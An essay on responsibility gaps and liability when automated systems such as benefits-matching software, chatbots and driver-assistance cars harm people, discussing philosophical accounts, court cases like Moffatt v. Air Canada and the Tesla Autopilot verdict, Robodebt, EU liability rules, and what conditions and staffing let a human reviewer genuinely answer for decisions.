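People harmed by a machine may want compensation, punishment or both. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues that it is fairly easy to make sure someone compensates them, for example through an insurance fund or a rule that makes the manufacturer pay without proof of fault. Finding someone to punish is harder. Danaher cites psychological research suggesting that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. As robots do more of society's work, they will cause more of its injuries. But robots lack the mental capacities that guilt requires, and their makers often neither intended the harm nor recklessly risked it. Even when the makers share some blame, each person's share may be tiny compared with the injury. People will therefore want to punish somebody but find nobody who deserves it, which Danaher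 calls the retribution gap.

A strict believer in retribution could answer that nothing is missing, since no guilty person has gone free. Danaher accepts that premise but thinks the unsatisfied wish to punish someone is still dangerous. People may find a scapegoat or lose trust in the courts. Companies might even protect themselves by designing robots that attract blame, for instance by making them look more human. A human reviewer would draw blame away from a company much more effectively than a human-looking robot.

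*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* replies that our retributive intuitions can't justify punishing anyone for a robot's harm if there is no clear candidate for blame. This seems right, because the anger of the man who lost his flat shows that something terrible happened to him but isn't evidence against any particular official. The retribution gap is therefore a poor reason to add a reviewer. It also gives us grounds for suspicion when an organisation adds one, since the reviewer may be there only to take the blame.

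The lack of anyone who can fairly be blamed is only one of the four responsibility gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*.

| Gap | What is missing | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A road crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to others | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
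| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to a public forum | A government that bases decisions on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to fulfil them | Engineers who look only at a technology's benefits |

A reviewer can close one of these gaps and leave another open. A doctor who read an AI's diagnosis carefully may have nothing to feel guilty about and still be unable to explain it to her patient. Even when nobody did anything wrong, an official may be able to explain why the agency stopped someone's payments.

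The public accountability gap is a particular problem for a benefits agency. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how, when agencies automate, discretion moves from the caseworkers who used to meet citizens to software specialists and data analysts, whose work the public hardly sees. Some of these people work for outside companies. In several American states, contractors were unable or unwilling to explain why their welfare systems had failed. If the agency then puts a reviewer in the caseworker's old role, that role no longer carries the discretion it once did.

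### Whether the gap is real, and whether it matters

A simple reply to both Matthias and Sparrow is that whoever decided to use the machine remains responsible for what it does. A man who lets a fierce dog loose in a park can't predict or control which child it will bite, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Similarly, an agency that knows its program will confuse some people with their namesakes is to blame if it stops their payments without checking. Schulzke gives Sparrow a related answer in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that the military chain of command offers a way to settle who is responsible for autonomous weapons.

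This resolves many supposed gaps, but only where the deployer took an unreasonable risk. Suppose the agency had tested its program thoroughly and kept staff on hand to correct mistakes within a day, but the man still lost his flat through a very unlikely series of delays. The agency may have done nothing wrong. Insisting that someone at the top must still be guilty can lead to injustice. Danaher gives the example of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese commander whom the Americans executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes.

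Perhaps we should accept the gaps that remain. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we still build them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute this view of AI to the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who would accept some harms for which nobody is to blame, provided the technology lowers the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

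Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute. Engineers broadly agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, but it is much less clear what it means for a system whose behaviour emerges from the work of many companies and users. This is a fair objection to applying the bridge comparison to the most complicated systems. Reasonable care is clearer for the benefits agency, which should test the matches, warn people in good time before stopping their payments, and have somebody answer the telephone.

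How often gaps occur matters too. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he rejects a weapon that typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Similarly, an agency should worry if most of its mistakes are nobody's fault, because its staff then have less reason to prevent the next one.

A deeper disagreement is about what blame is for, and no fact about computers can settle it. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate corresponds to an old dispute about the significance of "reactive attitudes", the philosopher's term for responses such as resentment and gratitude. People who think that resentment is part of treating one another as people will be troubled if it has no proper target, while those who see blame only as a way of improving behaviour will ask whether retraining staff or fining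 the agency would work as well.

Looking for the missing control may be more productive than looking for the missing culprit. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". An agency could use a similar distinction. If somebody was at fault but nobody can find out who, the agency needs better records. If the people who ought to control the program don't, records won't help, and the agency has to change who can alter the matching rules. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also favour control as a remedy, and want designers to consider people, rules and machines together so that the whole system responds to the relevant human reasons and suits human abilities. These measures can prevent future evictions and make it clear who should answer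 for them, but a man who has already lost his flat still won't know whom he may blame.

Some gaps might even be welcome. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Whichever patient a doctor chooses, the other's family may blame her for the death, and she may blame herself for years. If a machine chose, nobody would have to bear that blame. But somebody still has to decide beforehand whether the machine should favour the younger patient or the sicker one, so people would still make much of the choice, only earlier. Managers would also be tempted to describe an ordinary failure as a tragic choice. The agency that stopped the disabled man's payments faced no such choice, because it could have phoned him.

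### Accepting blame in advance

When nobody can fairly be blamed for what an automated system does, someone might still agree to take responsibility for it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in war, but they think he overlooked what they call "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high standing could agree to accept responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do, even if that person wouldn't otherwise be responsible for it. For opaque medical AI, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose "shared responsibilization", in which no single volunteer would take on all the responsibility.

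The only purpose of this arrangement is to keep someone accountable. The volunteer doesn't have to approve any individual strike, and nobody expects the signature to make the weapon more accurate.

But accepting blame doesn't make it deserved. If a father takes responsibility for a window that his daughter broke, he owes the neighbour a new window and an apology, and the neighbour can rightly be annoyed if he doesn't pay. It would still be odd for the neighbour to think of him as a vandal. The difference is plainer for more serious wrongs. No decent court would let a mother serve her son's prison sentence, even if she sincerely offered.

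The volunteer takes on a set of duties. A general who has signed the blank cheque has to face the families of the soldiers who were trying to surrender, explain why the army used the weapon, arrange compensation and perhaps resign. If he refuses, he deserves blame for breaking his word. He may also deserve blame for signing without asking what the weapon does to people who surrender, but that is ordinary recklessness, and he would be guilty of it even if he hadn't signed.

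These duties are worth having. Sparrow says the relatives of dead enemies are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. The general can tell them who is responsible and why he deployed the weapon, but not why it attacked that particular group of men.

It helps if the rules are clear beforehand. Danaher discusses a proposal to treat the senior managers of robotics companies like military commanders, and grants that announcing this in advance would make them more appropriate targets of blame. Notice makes it fairer to demand payment, because managers can buy insurance or stay out of the business. It is less clear that notice affects guilt. A rule that an office's youngest employee takes the blame for all computer errors would be absurd even if everybody knew it in advance.

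The requirement of high standing therefore matters. A general can refuse to use a weapon, or demand more tests before he agrees to answer for it. A reviewer on a temporary contract may have "accepted responsibility" in a clause she had to sign to get the job, and she can't withdraw the program from use. The agency's director is a much better candidate for a blank cheque than the reviewer. By 2023 Matthias was looking higher still, and said that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, according to The Irish Times.

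### What a reviewer changes

Matthias considered adding a reviewer and dismissed the idea in a footnote. He was discussing a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. An expert could verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias says that if there were an expert for every machine, nobody would need the machines. A benefits agency differs because it already has staff and buys the program to save their time. But if checking a match properly takes 20 minutes and deciding from scratch used to take 25, the program saves only five minutes. The agency is then under pressure to give its reviewer less time than she needs to understand what she is approving.

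Sparrow is a little more optimistic. He thinks that having a human operator approve every use of lethal force would avoid his problem in the short to medium term. He doesn't expect this to last, because an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. He also points out that approval may not be enough. If a fighter pilot shoots down an aircraft because an AI system wrongly marked it as hostile, it isn't obvious that we can blame the pilot.

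So it matters what the reviewer knows and can do. Suppose the agency had required a reviewer to confirm the program's decision about the disabled man. In every version of the story she presses "confirm", the payments stop, and he loses his flat.

Suppose first that she has both knowledge and control. Her screen shows that the job began while the man was in a hospital 300 miles from the employer. She has 20 minutes for the case and can reject the match without asking anyone. She notices that something is wrong, but it is late on Friday and she confirms the match anyway. She is to blame for failing to stop the mistake, though she isn't responsible for how others set up the matching. Before the agency hired her, perhaps nobody was to blame for such mistakes, so in this case having a reviewer closes the gap.

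The reviewer can also be fairly blamed only if she did something wrong. If she had read everything and made a reasonable mistake, she wouldn't be to blame either, and the gap would remain. A good reviewer can't guarantee that someone will be to blame, but she can tell the man or a tribunal what she looked at and why she believed it, which is much of what accountability in Bovens's sense requires.

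Now suppose she has control but lacks knowledge. She may reject any match, but she sees only a name and the words "97% match", and has no more reason to reject this one than the hundred before it. She isn't to blame unless her ignorance is her own fault, for example because she had known for months that the percentages were unreliable and told nobody. If the program is so opaque that no record would have revealed the error, she has a good excuse, and the gap remains unless somebody else was at fault.

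She may instead have knowledge but no control. She sees that the dates don't fit, but her manager has forbidden reviewers to reject any match above 95%, and the software enforces the rule. The payments will stop whatever she does. She may deserve some blame for not reporting the problem, if she could have told someone who would have acted on it, but she doesn't deserve blame for stopping the payments. Her manager is a better candidate for that blame, especially if reviewers had warned him about the rule. If he is to blame, there is no gap in responsibility, and the reviewer contributes mainly as a witness.

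Finally, suppose she has neither. She receives 900 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, which leaves 30 seconds for each. She sees only the name and the percentage, and has to confirm everything above 95%. Some real operators have had a veto but even less time. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, people operating the American Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, with confusing and often incorrect displays and too little training.

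In this last version, the agency has gained only an employee it can name. The program would have stopped the payments without her, and she can tell the man only what it showed on her screen. Everyone who had a good excuse before she arrived still has one, and so does she. The agency can dismiss her and a law could make her pay, so there is now someone to hold liable. But if the manager who shortened the warning period was at fault after all, the man may stop looking for him because he already has her name.

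## Choosing who answers for the harm

The man who lost his flat has the reviewer's name, but he needs somebody who can explain what went wrong and pay for it. He could also turn to the manager or minister in charge, the deployer (here the benefits agency), or the developer that sold the program. Courts and public inquiries have chosen each of these four to answer for harm, and they don't always have to find that the chosen party deserves blame.

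### The four candidates

Control and information matter in choosing who answers for the harm because a penalty does the most good when it falls on somebody who could have noticed the problem and stopped it. Benefit matters because it seems unfair for an agency to keep the savings from automation while others bear the losses. The victim also needs a defendant who can pay, or at least one whom a court or employer can punish.

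| | Control over the outcome | Access to information | Benefit from the system | Ability to pay or be punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Over single cases, if she has time and authority | What her screen and the file show | Her wage | Can lose her job, but can't pay for a lost home |
| Senior official or manager | Over targets, staffing and thresholds | Reports, and anything he asks for | Budget savings, perhaps promotion | Can lose office, but can't compensate thousands of people |
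| Deployer | Over whether and how to use the system | Case files, complaints and override figures, but often not the code | Most of the savings | Can usually pay, but can't go to prison |
| Developer | Over design, testing and warnings | The code and test results, but few individual cases | Revenue from sales | Can pay if it is large or insured |

The case for holding the reviewer responsible is strongest when she really makes the decision, because she may be the last person who can stop a mistake and the only one who ever looks at the claimant's file. If she doesn't really decide, the only reasons to choose her are that she is easy to find and fire.

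Unlike a reviewer, a senior official can change the system for everyone. But he can truthfully say that nobody told him about a particular case, and if ignorance protects him, he has a reason not to ask. A rule that holds him responsible for what he should have found out removes that reason.

The deployer does fairly well on all four criteria, but punishing it may not affect the people who made the mistake. If a court fines a benefits agency, the money comes from taxpayers or from the budget for claimants, and the manager who set a bad threshold may keep his job. The developer can fix a flaw in one place for every agency that uses the program. But it may not know that an agency has switched off a safeguard, and its contract may make the agency pay for any harm.

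### The professional who signs

Courts have quickly held lawyers responsible for citations that AI systems invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge faulted the lawyers for not checking the cases and for standing by them after others questioned whether they existed. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

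Penalties have since become heavier. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama thought fines weren't deterring anyone, so she publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, though she didn't sanction their firm. One of the lawyers had added citations from ChatGPT, and the other two hadn't checked them.

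The case closest to that of a reviewer who approves without reading is *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, decided by a federal court in Wyoming in February 2025. One lawyer had used an AI tool to draft a filing in which eight of the nine cited cases didn't exist. The judge fined him $3,000 and two colleagues $1,000 each, because their names were on the filing and trusting him didn't excuse their failure to verify it.

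These decisions seem fair because of the lawyer's position. A lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes and leave the case out if it can't be found. The lawyer also earns the fee and has a licence to lose. A benefits reviewer with 30 seconds for each case and no power to reject a match has a job to lose, but she lacks the lawyer's time, discretion and fee. The decisions about lawyers therefore give little support to holding her responsible just because she clicked "confirm".

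Court sanctions also do little for the victim. The fine in *Noland* went to the court, and a client whose case suffers from a lawyer's mistake has to sue separately for malpractice.

### The organisation that uses the system

A small Canadian case shows how much easier it is for victims when they can go straight to the deployer. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within days, and spent months corresponding with the airline without getting a refund.

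In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the Civil Resolution Tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website. He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest in interest and fees.

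Moffatt won without a lawyer and without finding out who had built the chatbot or why it gave the wrong answer. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. If Air Canada thought a supplier was at fault, it could take that up with the supplier. The main attraction of making the deployer answer is that the victim doesn't have to solve the problem of many hands before getting any money.

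The decision is a weak precedent, though. Rivers asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, so a deployer that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have avoided liability. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, and a better-prepared company might succeed with that defence. In an email discussion among private lawyers that includes Daly's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), the legal scholar Steve Hedley called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially.

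### The driver and the manufacturer

In other cases a court divides the loss. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously hurt.

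In August 2025 a jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and put the total loss at about $129 million. Under Florida law a defendant generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

McGee had already settled with the victims, so they received something for his share. But his 67% reduced what Tesla owed in compensation by about $86 million. If a driver has no money and no insurance, a rule like Florida's makes the victims bear his share. A company subject to such a rule gains financially from having a person in the loop, whether or not that person makes the product safer.

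Tesla's liability rested on safety features the car lacked. The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have had software to prevent drivers from using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, on that kind of road. They also said it needed a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Under one of Florida's tests, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was unsafe without it. A distracted driver is a foreseeable risk, so the driver's recklessness doesn't automatically excuse the manufacturer.

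Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed with three other trade associations, contends that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It notes that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. Florida law also requires courts to judge a product by the technology available when it was made. These points about causation are serious, and stronger than the Chamber's complaint that the verdict punishes innovation. Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that the victims answered in September that McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was. If he was, Tesla caused some of his carelessness.

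The punitive award is a separate dispute. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a company can behave badly enough to deserve punishment even if someone else contributed more to the accident, so Tesla's share of the responsibility can't settle whether it should be punished. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to erase the verdict or else limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million. On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, according to Curley (2026), *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate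 $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

### Ministers and officials

Australia has tried harder than most countries to make senior people answer for an automated system. *Fearful and forceless* (Jones) reports that the Australian government unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019 under a scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme looked for overpaid benefits by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year, much as Michigan's agency did with quarterly wages. People then had to prove that they hadn't been overpaid, and the system raised a debt against anyone who couldn't (Constantino, 2025, *Accountable AI*). The Federal Court ruled against the government in November 2019.

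A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the robodebt scheme in July 2023. AAP's *Ministers taken to task for unlawful robodebt scheme* summarises its findings on four former ministers. Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, had "allowed cabinet to be misled" about whether the scheme was legal. If Christian Porter had promptly asked for legal advice in early 2017, the scheme would probably have ended then. Alan Tudge knew by January 2017 that people were receiving inaccurate debt notices, but wasn't open to changing the basic process. Stuart Robert defended the debts with statistics he knew couldn't be right.

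All four defended themselves. Morrison called the findings about him wrong and unsubstantiated, and Porter said he had acted in good faith on the advice he received. Tudge rejected the criticism of his conduct, while Robert said he had worked hard to get legal advice and close the scheme down.

In Bovens's terms, the inquiry did well at getting an explanation and passing judgement. Consequences came more slowly and fell unevenly. In a sealed chapter of her report, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, referred individuals for possible civil action or prosecution. Six of the names went to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate because it thought an investigation wouldn't add value in the public interest. It later investigated and heard 39 witnesses in private.

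*NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an Independent Australia opinion piece strongly critical of the NACC, says the scenarios in the resulting 445-page report "all but exonerated" Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the department that ran the scheme. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times in all. It could fine or demote only those still employed.

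The government paid with taxpayers' money. It refunded the victims and in September 2025 agreed to a further A$475 million in compensation. Taxpayers also covered A$2.55 million in legal costs for the two former prime ministers and eight ministers who gave evidence. The ministers had plenty of control and could have obtained the information, but no individual could have repaid 433,000 people. The victims might still be waiting if compensation had depended on proving that a minister was personally at fault.

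Constantino suggests that appropriate human oversight might have prevented the worst harm. That depends on what the reviewers could do. A reviewer who could ask an employer for payslips would have found many false debts, but one who only checked that the system had averaged correctly would have approved them. Michigan's investigators seem to have approved their own system's findings in a similar way.

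### The European rules

Constantino also concludes that both the developer and the deployer must answer under the EU's AI Act. He reads Article 14 together with Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, although some lawyers read Article 14 as applying only to developers. The developer has to build a system that people can control, and the deployer has to put people in place who question its results and override wrong ones. Oversight doesn't work if only one of them complies. Regulators enforce these duties, but a victim who wants compensation has to rely on liability law.

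The new Product Liability Directive makes that easier for some victims. It replaces a 1985 directive, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so the old rules will govern many existing systems for years.

Under both directives, a manufacturer has to compensate people for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't negligent. The new one explicitly covers software as a product, including AI, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it still controlled the software, for example because it issued a faulty update or failed to issue one needed for safety.

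Victims often can't show what went wrong inside a program, so the directive shifts some of the burden of proof. A claimant with a plausible case can have the court order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

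Under another provision, a manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because a third party, such as the person overseeing the system, also contributed to the harm. Suppose defective diagnostic software misses a tumour, and a careless doctor approves the result. The developer has to compensate the patient in full, whereas in Florida it might owe her only a share of her loss, such as a third. It can then try to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital under national law. It can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.

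The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, which are the usual results of a wrongly refused loan, job or benefit.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to fill part of this gap. It would have helped people who claimed that an AI system had harmed them through someone's fault, and it could have applied to deployers as well as developers. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output, so the victim wouldn't have had to prove that link.

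According to its recitals, the proposal didn't need to cover harm that followed from a person's assessment if the AI system had only given information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such harm is no harder to trace than any other human mistake. That is true if the person really assessed the case, but an agency could have argued that its reviewer's click was an assessment in order to keep claimants from benefiting from the directive.

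In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Industry groups had argued that the Product Liability Directive and the AI Act made the proposal unnecessary, and the Commission was by then trying to simplify EU technology law. Axel Voss, who was leading work on the proposal in the European Parliament, objected.

Europeans who suffer a financial loss from an automated decision therefore still depend mostly on each country's rules about fault. They can also claim under the GDPR, which requires a controller to compensate anyone who suffers damage because it broke that law, unless it proves that it wasn't responsible in any way. For automated decisions, this liability again tends to fall on the deployer.

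### Moving liability outside the loop

American law also limits how far a seller can use a contract to escape liability for injuries from its products. But Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that developers can still use people as "liability shields". A developer can list the user's duties in a manual and refer to the manual in the contract. If the user then fails to supervise the system as instructed and an accident happens, the developer can argue that the user caused it. Tesla, for instance, told drivers in its Full Self-Driving manual that the car wasn't autonomous and that they must be ready to act immediately at all times.

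Tschider argues that courts shouldn't enforce terms that shift a developer's liability to individual users. People can't effectively supervise a fast system they don't understand, especially since automation bias inclines them to trust it. Developers often add a person as a fail-safe without designing the system for one. And a developer that can pass its liability to the user has less reason to test its product. She would still let sophisticated companies shift liability to one another.

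She wants to move liability from humans in the loop to humans outside it, meaning those who design, train, test and manage the system. Developers would have to meet a safety standard that assumes nobody is available to supervise. They could rely on a supervisor only if they made sure that person was properly prepared. A new federal agency would set the rules, keep a register of AI systems and impose penalties. Companies would have to document their risk assessments, and courts could see them.

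Victims could also sue under Tschider's scheme. If a system no longer changes after its release, they would argue that its design was defective, and they would have less need to describe a better one. She would reserve strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, for high-risk products and for systems that keep learning in use, because it may be impossible to find out why such a system failed.

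When Tschider wrote, Tesla had defeated most of the lawsuits over its driver-assistance features, and she didn't expect the others to succeed. The Miami verdict suggests that a jury can hold a developer liable under existing law. But it came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla may still get it overturned.

The opposite view is that the person who decides should bear the consequences. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that a reasonably safe product doesn't become unsafe because a reckless customer misuses it. If manufacturers have to pay whenever a safety feature could have been better, they may leave it out, and more people will die. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages innovation by giving companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have money at stake,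 and the stronger effect will probably differ between products.

A better argument for the Chamber's side is that only McGee could have decided to leave the phone on the floor. Drivers who know they will have to pay for a crash have a reason to watch the road, and they would have less reason if the manufacturer always paid. The same applies to a lawyer deciding whether to look up a citation.

Tschider could accept much of this. She grants that some people have the training, knowledge and control to take responsibility for a system, though she thinks most don't. So the two sides disagree more about how many people in the loop are really in control than about whether a person in control should answer for the harm. Holding one party liable also doesn't require excusing the other. A driver can lose his licence for recklessness while the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation for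 a defective car.

### Allocating one wrongful benefit cut

In the disabled man's case, who answers for the harm depends heavily on the approach. In one version, the reviewer had 30 seconds to check a 97% match, and her manager's rule made her confirm any match above 95%. The developer knew its percentages were unreliable without dates of birth but didn't warn the agency. The man lost €10,000 in missed payments, moving costs and higher rent.

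| Approach | Reviewer | Manager | Agency | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signing professional answers | Faces a fine or dismissal | Faces the same if his name is on the decision | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| The deployer answers, as in *Moffatt* | Explains what she saw | Faces discipline if the agency chooses | Pays €10,000 if it was careless | Pays only if the agency has a claim against it |
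| Fault is shared, as in *Benavides* | Bears a small share | Bears a larger share | Pays its own share and usually its employees' | Pays its own share |
| Senior people answer, as after Robodebt | Gives evidence | Explains the rule and may lose his post | Refunds the payments | Gives evidence |
| Product Liability Directive | Owes nothing under it | Owes nothing under it | Owes nothing under it | Pays for illness or damaged property, but not for the €10,000 |
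| Tschider's proposal | Is protected | Isn't the main target | Answers for its own duties as a user | Answers first, for the design and the missing warning |
| The person who decides answers | Bears everything, if "deciding" means confirming | Bears everything, if it means making the rule | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

The result of sharing fault depends on who the reviewer works for. Suppose a court assigns 5% of the responsibility for a €10,000 loss to her, 25% to the manager, 40% to the agency and 30% to the developer. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' mistakes, so the agency would owe €7,000 and the developer €3,000. If the reviewer was a self-employed contractor and the court assigned her 67%, as the jury did with McGee, the man might never receive the €6,700 she owed him.

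The European directive would help him only if losing his home had caused him a medically recognised illness or damaged his belongings. In that case, the developer would have to pay for the harm in full if its program was defective, however badly the manager had behaved. Tschider's proposal might let him sue over the missing warning, but she acknowledges that American courts often refuse to award damages for purely economic loss, so the statute would have to allow such damages.

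Under the last approach, the reviewer's manager is the one who decided, because he had settled the outcome before she opened the case. This is surprising because the approach's supporters would probably look first at the reviewer, who confirmed the match.

None of the approaches gives the man everything he needs. The best outcome for him would be for the agency to pay him the full €10,000 without making him prove who was careless, and then claim part of it back from the developer. The manager should have to explain the 95% rule to someone who can remove him. The reviewer should have to say what she saw on her screen and whether she had ever told anyone that the percentages were unreliable.

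## Giving the reviewer the means to answer

A reviewer who has only 30 seconds, a name and a percentage can tell the man who lost his flat little more than what was on her screen. If the agency wants her to answer for decisions, it has to give her enough power, knowledge and time to make that fair, and her time is expensive.

### Four conditions and how to check them

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. She needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what happens as a result. She needs epistemic access, enough knowledge to see that something is wrong and what would fix it. She needs the self-control to decide what to do and then do it. She also needs fitting intentions, because someone who doesn't care about the job won't do it well.

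According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. These are close to the usual conditions of control and knowledge, with control split into causal power and self-control. The split is useful because a reviewer may have a working override button but be too exhausted at the end of a shift to think about pressing it.

Sterz and colleagues wrote mainly about reducing risk, which is the quality purpose, and fitting intentions matter more for that purpose than for accountability. They imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and deliberately overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. His oversight is useless, but we can still blame him. It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible even if she has bad intentions, though her employer may have to answer too if it gave her a reason to neglect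 the job.

An inspector could check each condition in a day or two:

| Condition | What the inspector could do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Have the reviewer reject a test case and follow it to the end | The original result stands, or a manager has to agree first |
| Epistemic access | Pick a recent decision and ask her to explain it from what she could see at the time | She can only repeat the score |
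| Self-control | Sit with her for a shift and compare her early decisions with her late ones | She stops opening files as the day goes on |
| Fitting intentions | Read her targets and the disciplinary records of colleagues | Overrides get people into trouble but approvals never do |

The penalties in the last row can limit the reviewer's causal power as well as distort her intentions, as the Polish job advisers found. In 2019, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advised that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

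The ICO also wanted organisations to look out for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed the case. The second condition is essential because a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. If a benefits system gets 4% of claims wrong, a perfect reviewer would still agree with it 96% of the time.

Some remedies have side effects. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has to file a report whenever she overrides the system may accept a doubtful result because she can't explain her doubt well enough. The agency could ask her for a short reason when she agrees as well, which would be fairer but slower. It could also hide the score until she has formed her own opinion, so that it doesn't influence how she reads the file, but people seem to like such systems less.

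### How long a proper review takes

Time is the easiest thing for an inspector to calculate. A reviewer who gets 300 cases in a 7.5-hour day has 90 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, she can do 45 a day, and a batch of 10,000 claims would take her about 222 working days, or roughly a year. At 90 seconds each, she would finish in just over 33 working days.

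The number of reviewers that an agency needs is

*n* × *t* / *d*,

where *n* is the number of cases that arrive each day, *t* is the minutes that a file needs and *d* is the minutes that each reviewer spends reviewing. With 300 cases, ten minutes per file and 450 minutes in the day, the answer is 6.7, so the agency needs seven people. If breaks, training and phone calls take up a fifth of the day, it needs nine. An agency that has hired one person for this work has in effect decided that most of the files will go unread.

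Reviews that average 90 seconds can also be very unequal. If the reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 30 difficult cases, that takes five hours and leaves about 33 seconds for each of the other 270. This may be a sensible way to catch mistakes, but she can't answer for the 270 as she can for the 30, and the agency shouldn't attach her name to all 300 as if she could.

Time pressure can take away the reviewer's causal power as well as weaken her knowledge. Sterz and colleagues point out that if she has only a fraction of a second to override a result, she may not manage to press the button.

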